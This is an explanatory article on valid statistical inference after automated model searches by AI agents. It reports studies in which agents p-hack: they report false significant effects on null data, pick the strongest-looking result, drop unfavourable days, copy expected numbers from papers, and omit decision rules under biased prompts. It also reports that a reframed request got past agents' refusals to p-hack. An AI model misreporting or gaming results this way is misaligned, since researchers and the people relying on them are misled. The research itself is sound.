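# Valid statistical inference for models found by automated AI search

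## Why does ordinary statistical inference fail after a model search?

Statistical inference uses a limited sample to draw conclusions about a population, or about the process behind the data, and to estimate how far those conclusions could be wrong. Its two most common tools, the p-value and the confidence interval, assume that the analyst chose the model and the hypothesis before seeing the data, which is often not the case. Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner, in *Post-Selection Inference*, quote a 1940 warning by the statistician Harold Hotelling against picking the most significant of many results and "treating it as if it were the only one examined".

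AI agents, language models that can write and run code on their own, have made this habit fast and inexpensive. In an experiment from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to one dataset and reported a single one. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The reported model may well be good, but its p-value overstates the evidence because the formula assumes that no other model was considered.

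### How an automated search works

An automated search is a program, often an agent, that proposes models, scores them on data and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Each model it tries is a candidate, whether or not anyone reports it. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a simple version that runs on an ordinary coding assistant. The researcher writes the instructions and an evaluator, a program that the agent must not change and that gives every candidate one score, such as its average forecast error. The search then repeats four steps:

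1. The agent reads the log of earlier attempts and rewrites the one script it may edit.
2. The evaluator runs the script on the data and returns a score.
3. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the new script. Otherwise it restores the old one.
4. The agent records the attempt in the log and starts again, until the budget runs out.

In older searches, the researcher usually listed the options beforehand, such as which of twenty variables could enter a regression. An agent that writes code has no such list. Shin told the agent to tune one forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but the searches moved into other methods as easy improvements ran out.

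Several well-known systems share this design. Karpathy's open-source *autoresearch* (2026) lets an agent edit the training program of a small language model, train the model for five minutes and keep the change if the error on validation text falls. That allows about 100 experiments a night. VentureBeat reported that in one two-day run the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements, which also worked on larger models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) keeps a population of programs and uses language models to generate variations on the promising ones. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which arranges its candidates in a tree so that it can go back to an earlier branch when a line of edits stalls. Nature published the ERA paper in May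 2026 (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*).

A candidate's score on a sample of data depends on both its quality and chance variation in the sample. When the score is exact, a long search causes no statistical problem. For example, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve to look for mathematical objects such as graphs with as many edges as possible. The evaluator there counts the edges, so even the best of a million graphs has exactly as many edges as its score.

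### p-values, confidence intervals and coverage

A null hypothesis is the claim that there is nothing to find, for instance that a drug has no effect or that a classifier does no better than guessing. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one in the data. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If the analyst fixed the test in advance and the null hypothesis is true, at most 5% of samples will give a significant result.

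A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Coverage depends on the whole procedure, including any model search, so a search can make it fall far below 95% even if every formula is correct.

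The search sample is all the data the search may use, including the part whose scores guide it, which machine-learning researchers often call the validation set. A holdout is data the researcher keeps out of the search and uses to evaluate its results.

### The best of many candidates

Suppose an agent builds 1,000 classifiers for a yes-or-no question, and each answers by tossing a coin. The evaluator scores them all on the same 1,000 cases. Each classifier's true accuracy is 50%, and the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points, so most score between 47% and 53%. But the largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best classifier scores about 55%.

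An analyst who saw only the winner would compute a p-value of about 0.0006 and a 95% interval from 52% to 58%. That interval misses the true value of 50%, as would the interval from nearly every repetition of the search.

| Coin-flip classifiers tried | Expected score of the best | Ordinary one-sided p-value of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 54.0% | 0.006 |
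| 1,000 | 55.1% | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 0.00006 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks as the sample gets larger. On 100,000 cases, the best of 1,000 coin-flippers would score only about 50.5%. Real candidates also resemble one another, since many are small edits of the same script, so the winner's excess is smaller than in the table.

The winning candidate's estimate is biased upward, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated this by computing ordinary 90% intervals for whichever candidate looked best. When no candidate had any real effect, the intervals contained the true value in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. Coverage was 78% with medium effects and 89% with strong ones, close to the intended 90%. Coverage improves because a strong candidate wins on nearly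 every sample, so the data hardly influence the choice. It is worst when the signal is weak, which is also when researchers are most tempted to run a long search.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops (2026)* measured the effect in an actual search. An optimiser called GEPA rewrote the instructions given to a language model and picked the best version for each of two text-classification tasks by its accuracy on validation examples. With 16 validation examples, the winners appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but on 600 separate examples they gained only 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation examples, the apparent gains fell to 3.0 and 3.7 points, while the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The large gap with 16 examples is unsurprising, because the standard error on that many examples is about 12 points for a classifier that is right two times in three.

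Shin's searches had more mixed results. Three runs, with 661 experiments in all, searched for better ways to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. On the search sample, the three winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% below those of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin scored them on 36 later quarters, which were added only after the searches had ended. Two methods beat the average, by about 5% and 19%, and the third did 9% worse. None of these differences was statistically significant on so short a holdout.

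Ordinary inference fails after a model search when the same data are used both to choose a variant and to test it. Trying many variants does not cause the failure by itself. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated model variants that all fell just short of a real improvement. When Guo fixed the variant before looking at the decisive data, it wrongly passed the threshold for adoption in 0.052% of trials. When Guo chose the most favourable of 64 variants on those data and tested it on the same data, the rate rose to 3.8%. When Guo chose the same way but tested on fresh data, the rate was 0.063%. A false adoption also affects the rest of the search, because the adopted model becomes the starting point for later candidates.

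### Correcting for the number of tests

The same problem appears when an agent runs many hypothesis tests. If 100 null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent, the chance that none comes out significant at the 5% level is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests a p-value must be 0.0005 or less. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the chances for each test, and 100 × 0.0005 is 5%. This holds even when the tests are related. For confidence intervals, the correction widens each interval so that all of them contain their true values in at least 95% of samples. Any one of them, including the winner's, is then safe to report. In the coin-flip example, a classifier picked from 1,000 would have to score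 a little over 56% to pass, so the typical winner, at 55%, would fail.

The Bonferroni correction adds up the error chances over a list of tests, and that list must not depend on the data. Suppose an agent plots the data, notices that a treatment seems to work only in women over fifty, and runs one test on that group. The log contains one test, so the correction divides 0.05 by one and leaves the threshold unchanged. With a different sample, the agent would have noticed and tested a different group. The correction must also count the tests the agent would have run on other samples, and nobody has a list of them.

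Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found that agents often apply corrections of this kind to their own results, and that these corrections fail because the data shaped the list of analyses the agent corrected for. A researcher can avoid this problem by fixing a list large enough to contain any analysis the agent might choose. A regression with 20 possible variables has 1,048,576 subsets of variables, and a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00000005 covers one test in each, but only very strong effects pass it. It is hard to say what the list would be for an agent that can write any program.

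### Selection without intent

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result and then reporting that one. In a 2013 manuscript, *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that p-values are distorted in the same way even when nobody is deliberately searching for a significant result. A researcher may start with a hypothesis and test it only once. But if the researcher would have dropped other outliers or compared other groups had the data looked different, that test was one of many possible tests, and its p-value is too small.

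In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent studies how a rise in the minimum wage affects employment, and it can look at teenagers or at adults. It reports on teenagers because their estimated response is larger. The test for teenagers would be valid if the researcher had asked for it beforehand. But the agent picks teenagers mostly in samples where chance has exaggerated their response, and in those samples small p-values are more common than they should be. This problem arises even though the agent carried out its analysis correctly and described it accurately.

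The experiment by Miao and colleagues shows such forks in agents' notes. They gave agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, told them to analyse the data rigorously, and asked for no particular result. Two agents with opposite beliefs saw almost the same negative estimate from a plain regression. One treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and decided to control for them. Either step would look reasonable in a published paper. The two groups had nearly identical results in the first of ten rounds, and the gap widened as the rounds went on.

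An instruction to be honest is therefore a weak safeguard. How often agents go wrong depends on the model and the prompt. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding on simulated data with no real effects, the agents produced significant results in 54% to 98% of runs.

### What kind of claim the search supports

How much selection matters and how to correct for it also depend on what the researcher wants to conclude. After a search, a researcher might claim that a model predicts well, that some effect is not zero, or that the model describes the true structure behind the data. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

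A claim about prediction is the easiest to check. Researchers can score the model on data that played no part in the search and that resemble the cases where people will use it. For a genomics task, Aygün and colleagues ran ERA's search on one dataset and reported the winning program's performance on separate benchmark datasets with about 1.7 million cells. That performance measures how well the program works on such data, regardless of why it works.

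When a researcher claims that an effect is not zero, the model search affects both which quantity the claim is about and the estimate of it. Kuchibhotla and colleagues point out that the coefficient of one variable, such as schooling in a model of wages, means something different depending on which other variables the model adjusts for, and can even change sign. So the researcher has to say which quantity the claim is about, and then use a test that remains valid although the data helped to choose that quantity. Good predictions do not replace either step. Shin discusses an agent that searches for the best way to predict wages from everything except schooling, and notes that if the evaluator rewarded a small p-value for schooling instead, the loop would amount to "automated p-hacking". Even a valid test would show only an association. To say that schooling raises wages, the researcher must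 also argue that nothing missing from the model affects both schooling and wages.

Claims about structure need the most evidence, because very different models can predict equally well. For example, one of Shin's two successful searches screened the forecasters and weighted them by recent accuracy, while the other ranked them and corrected for the latest error. Both beat the simple average on later data, but that does not show how the forecasters' errors arise. More data of the same kind may never settle such a question. A model in which A causes B and a model in which B causes A can fit the same observations equally well. An experiment that changes A can distinguish them, but a holdout drawn from the same observations cannot.

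One of Nature's referees raised a related objection to the ERA paper, that its results demonstrated engineering and optimisation more than scientific discovery (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The referee noted that five of the paper's six tasks were predictive modelling and that the sixth, numerical integration, came closer to scientific inference only in a computational sense.

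## How often do AI agents report effects that do not exist?

To count an agent's false findings, researchers need data that they know contain no effects. Gunsilius and colleagues created such data by simulating a randomised trial of an employment-support programme. Each simulated trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half at each site joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, at six and at twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome because the equations that generated the outcomes did not include it.

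Each agent received the data, a codebook and a prompt asking for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The codebook required a regression of an outcome on whether the person had joined the programme. The agent chose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and any extra control variables. The prompt invited the agent to compare these options, but also told it to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

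OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 usable runs, and the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88 of 100. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported one in 74 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 52 of 97. A test chosen in advance would have produced a significant result in about 5 of 100 runs.

The agents' calculations were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written for trials of this kind on new datasets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a 5% test should. The excess false positives came from choosing which results to report. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of trials. The outcomes are related, so the actual figure is lower, and Luna's 98% implies that it also searched through groups of participants and sets of control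 variables.

### Placebo treatments and real effects

Agents might behave unusually on simulated data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Luna on data from three published economics studies. Two were randomised trials, one of a workplace wellness programme and one of financial information for working mothers. In both trials, the researchers shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, which breaks any link between treatment and outcome but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. The third study was a consumer survey, to which they added an invented treatment that nobody had received. Luna reported significant effects in 99 of 102 datasets (97%). The researchers had disguised the studies, and a search of the logs found no sign that the agents had recognised them.

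In 99 other trials, the programme raised employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points. Luna reported a significant result in all of them, but in 12 it chose an outcome that the programme had not changed. When the effect was 9.6 points, it chose such an outcome once. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the 6.2-point effect in only 79% of trials. On this task, a significant result from Luna is therefore almost no evidence that the programme had an effect, since Luna reports one in 98% of trials without an effect and in 100% of trials with an effect.

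### Why the agents' own corrections do not help

Most of the agents counted their tests and corrected for them without being told to. The table covers only the runs that reported a significant effect, and all of those effects were false. The "opening" is the first 800 characters of the report.

| Agent | Tests counted (median) | Applied a correction | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Said in the opening that the finding fails |
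|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 10% | 54% |

The agents that counted more tests reported false effects less often, so the length of the search does not explain the differences between them, and how they used the results matters more.

Agents never returned the corrected p-value as their finding, partly because the task asked for a program that reran only the chosen analysis. Someone who read the report would often have learned that the finding was weak. If findings that the agent disowned in the opening of its report are not counted as false, the rate of false findings falls to about 26% for Sonnet and 25% for Opus, but stays at 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna. A pipeline that collects only the p-values would still include the disowned findings.

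The corrections are also invalid because the agents' lists of tests depend on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues showed how unstable these lists are using the fast-food restaurant dataset from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. Sol counted 26 specifications and applied the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, raising its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Given the same prompt, Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests on random subsets of the restaurants. It counted between 12 and 1,252 on the full data with shuffled state labels.

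Between 25% and 36% of the reruns on subsets also ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. The reruns produced 129 different analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for only 38 would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1. Correcting for only the analyses on Sol's list would not guarantee valid inference, but it would still make the finding non-significant.

Such corrections can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect, Sol reported the same, correct finding each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other 9, and it kept the effect in 30 of the 49. When Gunsilius and colleagues instead corrected for how Sol's choice of that analysis depended on the data, the effect survived in 39. Whether Sol kept a true effect depended partly on whether it happened to correct for multiple tests in that run.

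### Requests for a significant result

The prompt in the simulated trials never mentioned significance. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested more direct requests in 640 sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on four published papers that had found no effect. According to a summary on PyPI, the public index of Python software, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct. However, *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as finding that a reframed request got past these refusals.

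A tool described on PyPI deliberately searches for significant results, then calculates a p-value that accounts for the search. In its demonstration, the tool tried 1,000 of 25,920 defensible specifications on data with an effect of exactly zero, and the most significant result had a p-value of 0.001. The same search on 200 other datasets with no effect found a result at least that significant in 64% of them.

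Daley and colleagues built an agent at Meta that helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. The language model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculates every number. This guards against invented figures but not against choosing analyses for their results. One user asked, "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?" Another had noticed that the result would become significant without a certain date and wanted a valid reason to remove that date. The agent occasionally complied with such requests, and in a number of sessions it recommended dropping unfavourable days.

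Daley and colleagues do not say how often this happened. For the first request, the chance that at least one of four separate weeks shows a significant difference is about 19% if the change has no effect. Sliding the window one day at a time through a 28-day test gives 22 overlapping weeks to choose from. The team now audits sessions for searches across metrics and time windows, exclusions made after the fact, and extensions of a test whose results the user has already seen.

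An agent can also report a result that the data cannot produce. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents 221 tasks from published studies, ten of which were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognised all ten as impossible. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper.

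### When the true answer is unknown

On real questions, nobody knows which findings are false, but researchers can measure how much the answer depends on the analyst. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. The agents diverged widely, much as human researchers do, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 consistently chose different methods. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, used AI models to repeat an experiment first run with 164 human teams, and found that the models' results had a different distribution from the humans'. Adding agents to a study is therefore not equivalent to adding independent human analysts.

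In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models. Each AI analyst received one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the risk of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned footballers. Some prompts described the hypothesis neutrally, as plausible or as implausible. Others pushed the analyst to find support for it, and the strongest openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

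A second model audited every run and rejected a third of them, including more than half of those with a confirmation-seeking prompt. The spread of results remained among the runs that passed. An audit can catch invented numbers and unsuitable tests, but it gives no grounds for rejecting an analysis that is defensible by itself and happened to give the desired answer.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, distinguished an agent's estimates from the conclusion it draws from them. They asked Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run and Codex about 18, and both agents' estimates were broadly in line with those of the human teams.

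When a different prompt instructed the agents to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code judged it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, while its estimates hardly changed. An analyst can protect the conclusion with a decision rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code left out its rule under the new prompt rather than loosening it. A reviewer who compared only the estimates would have missed the change.

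### Assigned beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing beliefs about immigration. Of the agents told to oppose immigration, 12 of 17 reported that it significantly reduces support for welfare, while 9 of the 17 told to favour it reported that it significantly increases support. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts and model and got nearly the same result, 13 of 18 and 9 of 19. When they ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its assigned belief. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues likewise found that an anti-immigration prompt changed their agents' methods but not the agents' overall estimates or verdicts.

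Luna still selected among results without the beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues asked it for "the most compelling finding" on the same question, for a team that worked with pro-immigration groups. Luna ran one regression for each of six welfare policies, got six negative estimates, and reported the policy with "the clearest negative estimate", which was the opposite of what the client would have wanted. It chose the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns, and in 11 of 20 when the client opposed immigration. The strength of the result affected Luna's choice, but the client's politics made no visible difference. In its log, Luna described the comparison of the six policies as a "breadth check" and not as a decision driven by results.

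As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose rerunning agents with different personas and collecting every analysis without major errors. Their m-value is the probability that an analysis chosen at random from this collection would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to human teams studying immigration and welfare, the teams' results were extreme more often than those of randomly chosen analyses would be. But the m-value depends on which personas the researcher includes, and it does not measure the evidence against the null hypothesis. Luna's finding had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, although Luna had picked it as the strongest of six.

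Gunsilius and colleagues link the disappearance of the persona effect to a broader finding by Queen and Zou (2026) that most results about language models vanish or weaken within 15 months of publication. Zou also co-authored the persona study. The rates that Gunsilius and colleagues published in November 2026 may therefore be out of date by early 2028.

### Agents that give up a claim

Some agents do resist prompts that encourage them to pick the best-looking result. With the minimum-wage data, the prompt told the agent to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" among those it could justify. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined in 97% of its reruns, and in about 90% it reported the same analysis whether or not the result looked good. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet declined just as often when the researchers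 disguised the data, so it does not seem to have declined because it recognized the famous study.

GPT-6-Luna declined in 3 of 3,000 reruns. It picked a given measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the smallest p-value, and it showed the same pattern when choosing whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. Yet a stronger model that reviewed Luna's analyses rated 98.5% of them methodologically sound.

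Sonnet was less restrained in the simulated trials, where it reported a false effect as its main finding in 74 of 100 runs. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The minimum-wage prompt openly asked for selection by statistical strength, while the simulated-trial prompt asked only for a compelling finding. That would fit the study by Asher and colleagues, in which reframing a request could overcome a refusal.

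In longer research projects, agents have made the opposite mistake of dismissing effects that may exist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those in the papers, then rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They presented their negative results as real findings, although their tests had too little data to detect an effect if there was one. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

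Two projects are too few to estimate a rate, but repeating one with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The agents in these projects could submit a negative result, whereas the prompt in the simulated trials required a finding. An agent that drops its hypotheses after weak tests is no more careful about evidence than one that reports nonexistent effects, and its reports need the same checks.

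### Prompt, model and freedom of choice

The measured rates vary with the model and the prompt, and neither reliably predicts how an agent will behave on the next task. The effect of freedom of choice is more stable. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna a fixed menu of 108 regressions on immigration and welfare and a rule for choosing one. When the rule was to report a named regression whatever its result, Luna did so in all 200 reruns on random subsets of the data, so it did not select a regression by its result.

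Another rule, which imitated pressure from a client, told Luna to report the named regression if the result was negative and significant, and otherwise to switch to the most negative alternative. Luna reported the named regression in 198 of 200 subsets where the p-value was at least as small as in the full data, and in 9 of 200 where the p-value was larger. It followed both rules exactly. The same agent with the same menu can produce a valid test or a badly biased one, depending on the rule in the prompt.

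## What does preregistration protect when the analyst is a program?

Preregistration is an obvious remedy for selection by results. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, define it as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. The researcher usually posts the plan to a public registry, which records the date. The researcher then collects the data, runs the planned analysis and reports all of its results.

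Preregistration keeps the p-value valid because the researcher would have run the same test on any other sample. But the researcher must be unable to consult the data before committing to a test. That is easy to believe in a clinical trial, because the patients have not yet taken the drug.

A preregistration is harder to believe when an agent analyses a file that is already on disk. A researcher can cheaply run an analysis, look at the result, register the plan that produced it and run it again. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses an objection by Horton, Filippas and Manning, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap reruns make undisclosed searching easier and a commitment more necessary. They do, but they also make a false commitment easier. Vaccaro's template asks researchers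 how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which helps only if they answer truthfully. Outsiders can trust a commitment more if it was made before the data or the measuring instrument existed, because nobody could have run the analysis first.

### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro simulated how much freedom a researcher has in an experiment that tests language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number seen beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models from different families that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

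An agent that analyses data has the same moving parts, plus its tools, its data files and its search. A plan for such an agent needs to fix all of them:

| Item | What the plan states | What an open choice allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, word for word | Rewording until the result appears |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Reporting whichever model agrees |
| Tools | Versions of the agent software, packages and scripts | Results that change with an update |
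| Data files | The files themselves | Replacing or trimming the data |
| Estimand (the exact quantity to estimate) | For example, the difference in employment after twelve months | Switching outcomes or groups |
| Exclusion rules | Which records to drop, and how to treat unreadable outputs | Dropping inconvenient cases |
| Decision rule | The test, the threshold and the smallest effect that counts | Moving the threshold |
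| Search budget | The number of candidates or hours, and when to stop | Stopping at a lucky moment |

Researchers can make such a freeze checkable. For each model, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, saved the plan, the numerical pass marks and the untouched held-out data in one commit (a dated snapshot of a code repository) before obtaining any held-out result for that model. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also recorded a hash of every script (a short string that changes if anyone edits the file), and its analysis stops if a hash does not match. But the repository is private, so outsiders cannot confirm the date of the freeze.

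*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also hashed its plan without registering it publicly. The researchers disclose that a test run of the analysis program showed them estimates for three of their four configurations before they froze the program. A registry would have dated the plan, but readers know about this early look only because the researchers reported it.

### Registering one analysis or a whole search

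If the plan names one analysis, the p-value from that analysis is valid on data nobody had consulted. If it lists several, the researcher can apply a Bonferroni correction, which works here because the data did not shape the list. Vaccaro suggests registering a grid of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results.

Nobody can list in advance the candidates an agent will try, but a researcher can register the search procedure. Suppose the registered plan is for an agent to build 1,000 coin-flip classifiers, as in the earlier example, and report the best one. The winner's p-value on the search sample is as misleading as it was without a plan, because registration documents the search but doesn't remove the selection within it.

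A later test of the winner can give a valid p-value. The researcher must commit in the plan to scoring the winner once, on data outside the search, with a stated test and threshold. The winner is then a single hypothesis fixed before those data are used, so the test needs no correction for the 999 discarded candidates. If the researcher plans to test the best five candidates instead, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. A researcher could register Shin's logged agent loop in this way.

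Preregistering an analysis rule does not make its p-values valid. Nosek and colleagues recommend decision trees, which state in advance what the analyst will do if, say, a variable is not normally distributed. But a tree could also include trying one exclusion rule after another and stopping when the p-value falls below 0.05. With five rules and independent results, that would produce a false positive in 23% of samples. The prompt that told Luna to replace an insignificant regression with a more negative one was a rule of this kind. Registration lets reviewers see such a rule and object to it.

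### Committing before the next model exists

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels. Since the texts and the model both exist, the researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit in advance to using a model that does not exist yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models and registers it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis then runs on the first eligible model to come out. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, and the researcher must also register what to do if that model returns too many unreadable answers.

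Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI. The researchers presumed that humans wrote them all, since the reviews predate widely available language models, and counted a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% as AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. The second day has fewer calories in about half of such pairs, and the researchers counted a hack if a model chose it at least 53% of the time.

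They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The configurations included a plain prompt, a prompt that described the diet intervention as promising, prompts with worked examples, more random sampling, and batches of ten items. Whenever a configuration produced a hack on one model, they checked whether it also produced one on the next model.

| Test | Hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model | Share that failed |
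|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| First model after registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% |

The 95% intervals for the two tasks are wide (54% to 88% and 58% to 84%). The last row reports a test of the protocol itself. Thomas and colleagues registered their procedure on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had produced hacks on the previous model, only one, a diary prompt with highly random sampling, did so on Grok 4.20.

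Most of the diary hacks look like chance results rather than prompts with a lasting bias. The thresholds are loose. On 100 diary pairs, a model guessing at random would reach the 53% threshold in about 31% of attempts. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59%, which only two of the 44 diary hacks reached. Of all 184 usable combinations of model and configuration in this task, 24% reached 53%. Configurations that had just reached it did so again on the next model only slightly more often, 27% of the time.

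There is more real carry-over in the peer reviews, where 12% of all combinations gave false positives but 26% of hacks recurred. For example, asking for ten reviews at once gave false positives on three successive models. Committing to a configuration in advance helps against both problems because the researcher can no longer choose one after seeing its result on the confirmatory model.

Thomas and colleagues also considered researchers who try to beat the protocol. At least 60% of hacks still failed when the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least half failed when the researcher registered models from a single company, although those samples were small. When Thomas and colleagues added a real effect to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The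 median wait for a new model was about ten days.

Waiting for a newer model without committing gives little protection, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack.

The protocol protects studies in which a language model produces the measurements, but it does little for a search that fits models to a fixed dataset. If an agent has found a chance pattern in a wage dataset, a newer agent can find the same pattern there.

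### Blind analysis of data that already exist

Particle physicists often settle on a method after the experiment has recorded its data, and they use blind analysis as a safeguard. They hide the part of the data where the effect would appear and develop the method on simulations. They add artificial signals of known size and check that the method recovers them. They look at the hidden data, or "unblind", only when the method is final.

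In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code agents such a protocol. The agents first fit their statistical model to simulated data only, then run the whole analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data to check that nothing breaks. The program then halts until a physicist approves, asks for changes or stops the analysis. Any change made at this point is only partly blind, because the 10% sample is also part of the final dataset.

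In one analysis, an agent measured how often Higgs bosons decay into tau particles, relative to the theoretical prediction, so the expected answer was 1. The first result after unblinding was 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then noticed that it had given the main background an arbitrary uncertainty, although it had already measured that background. Using the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The correction is reasonable, and the shift is smaller than the uncertainty. But the agent made the correction after unblinding, and it moved the result closer to the expected value. Nobody knows whether the agent would have looked for the mistake if its first answer had been 1.

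*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this opportunity. Agents develop an analysis program on one public simulated dataset. The researchers then freeze the program and run it on 10 to 40 sealed datasets with different true values. A program that always returns a Higgs mass of 125 GeV, the value in the literature, fails on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 60% of the expert analyses' score, and agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Freezing a program prevents later tuning, but the intervals it produces can still be too narrow.

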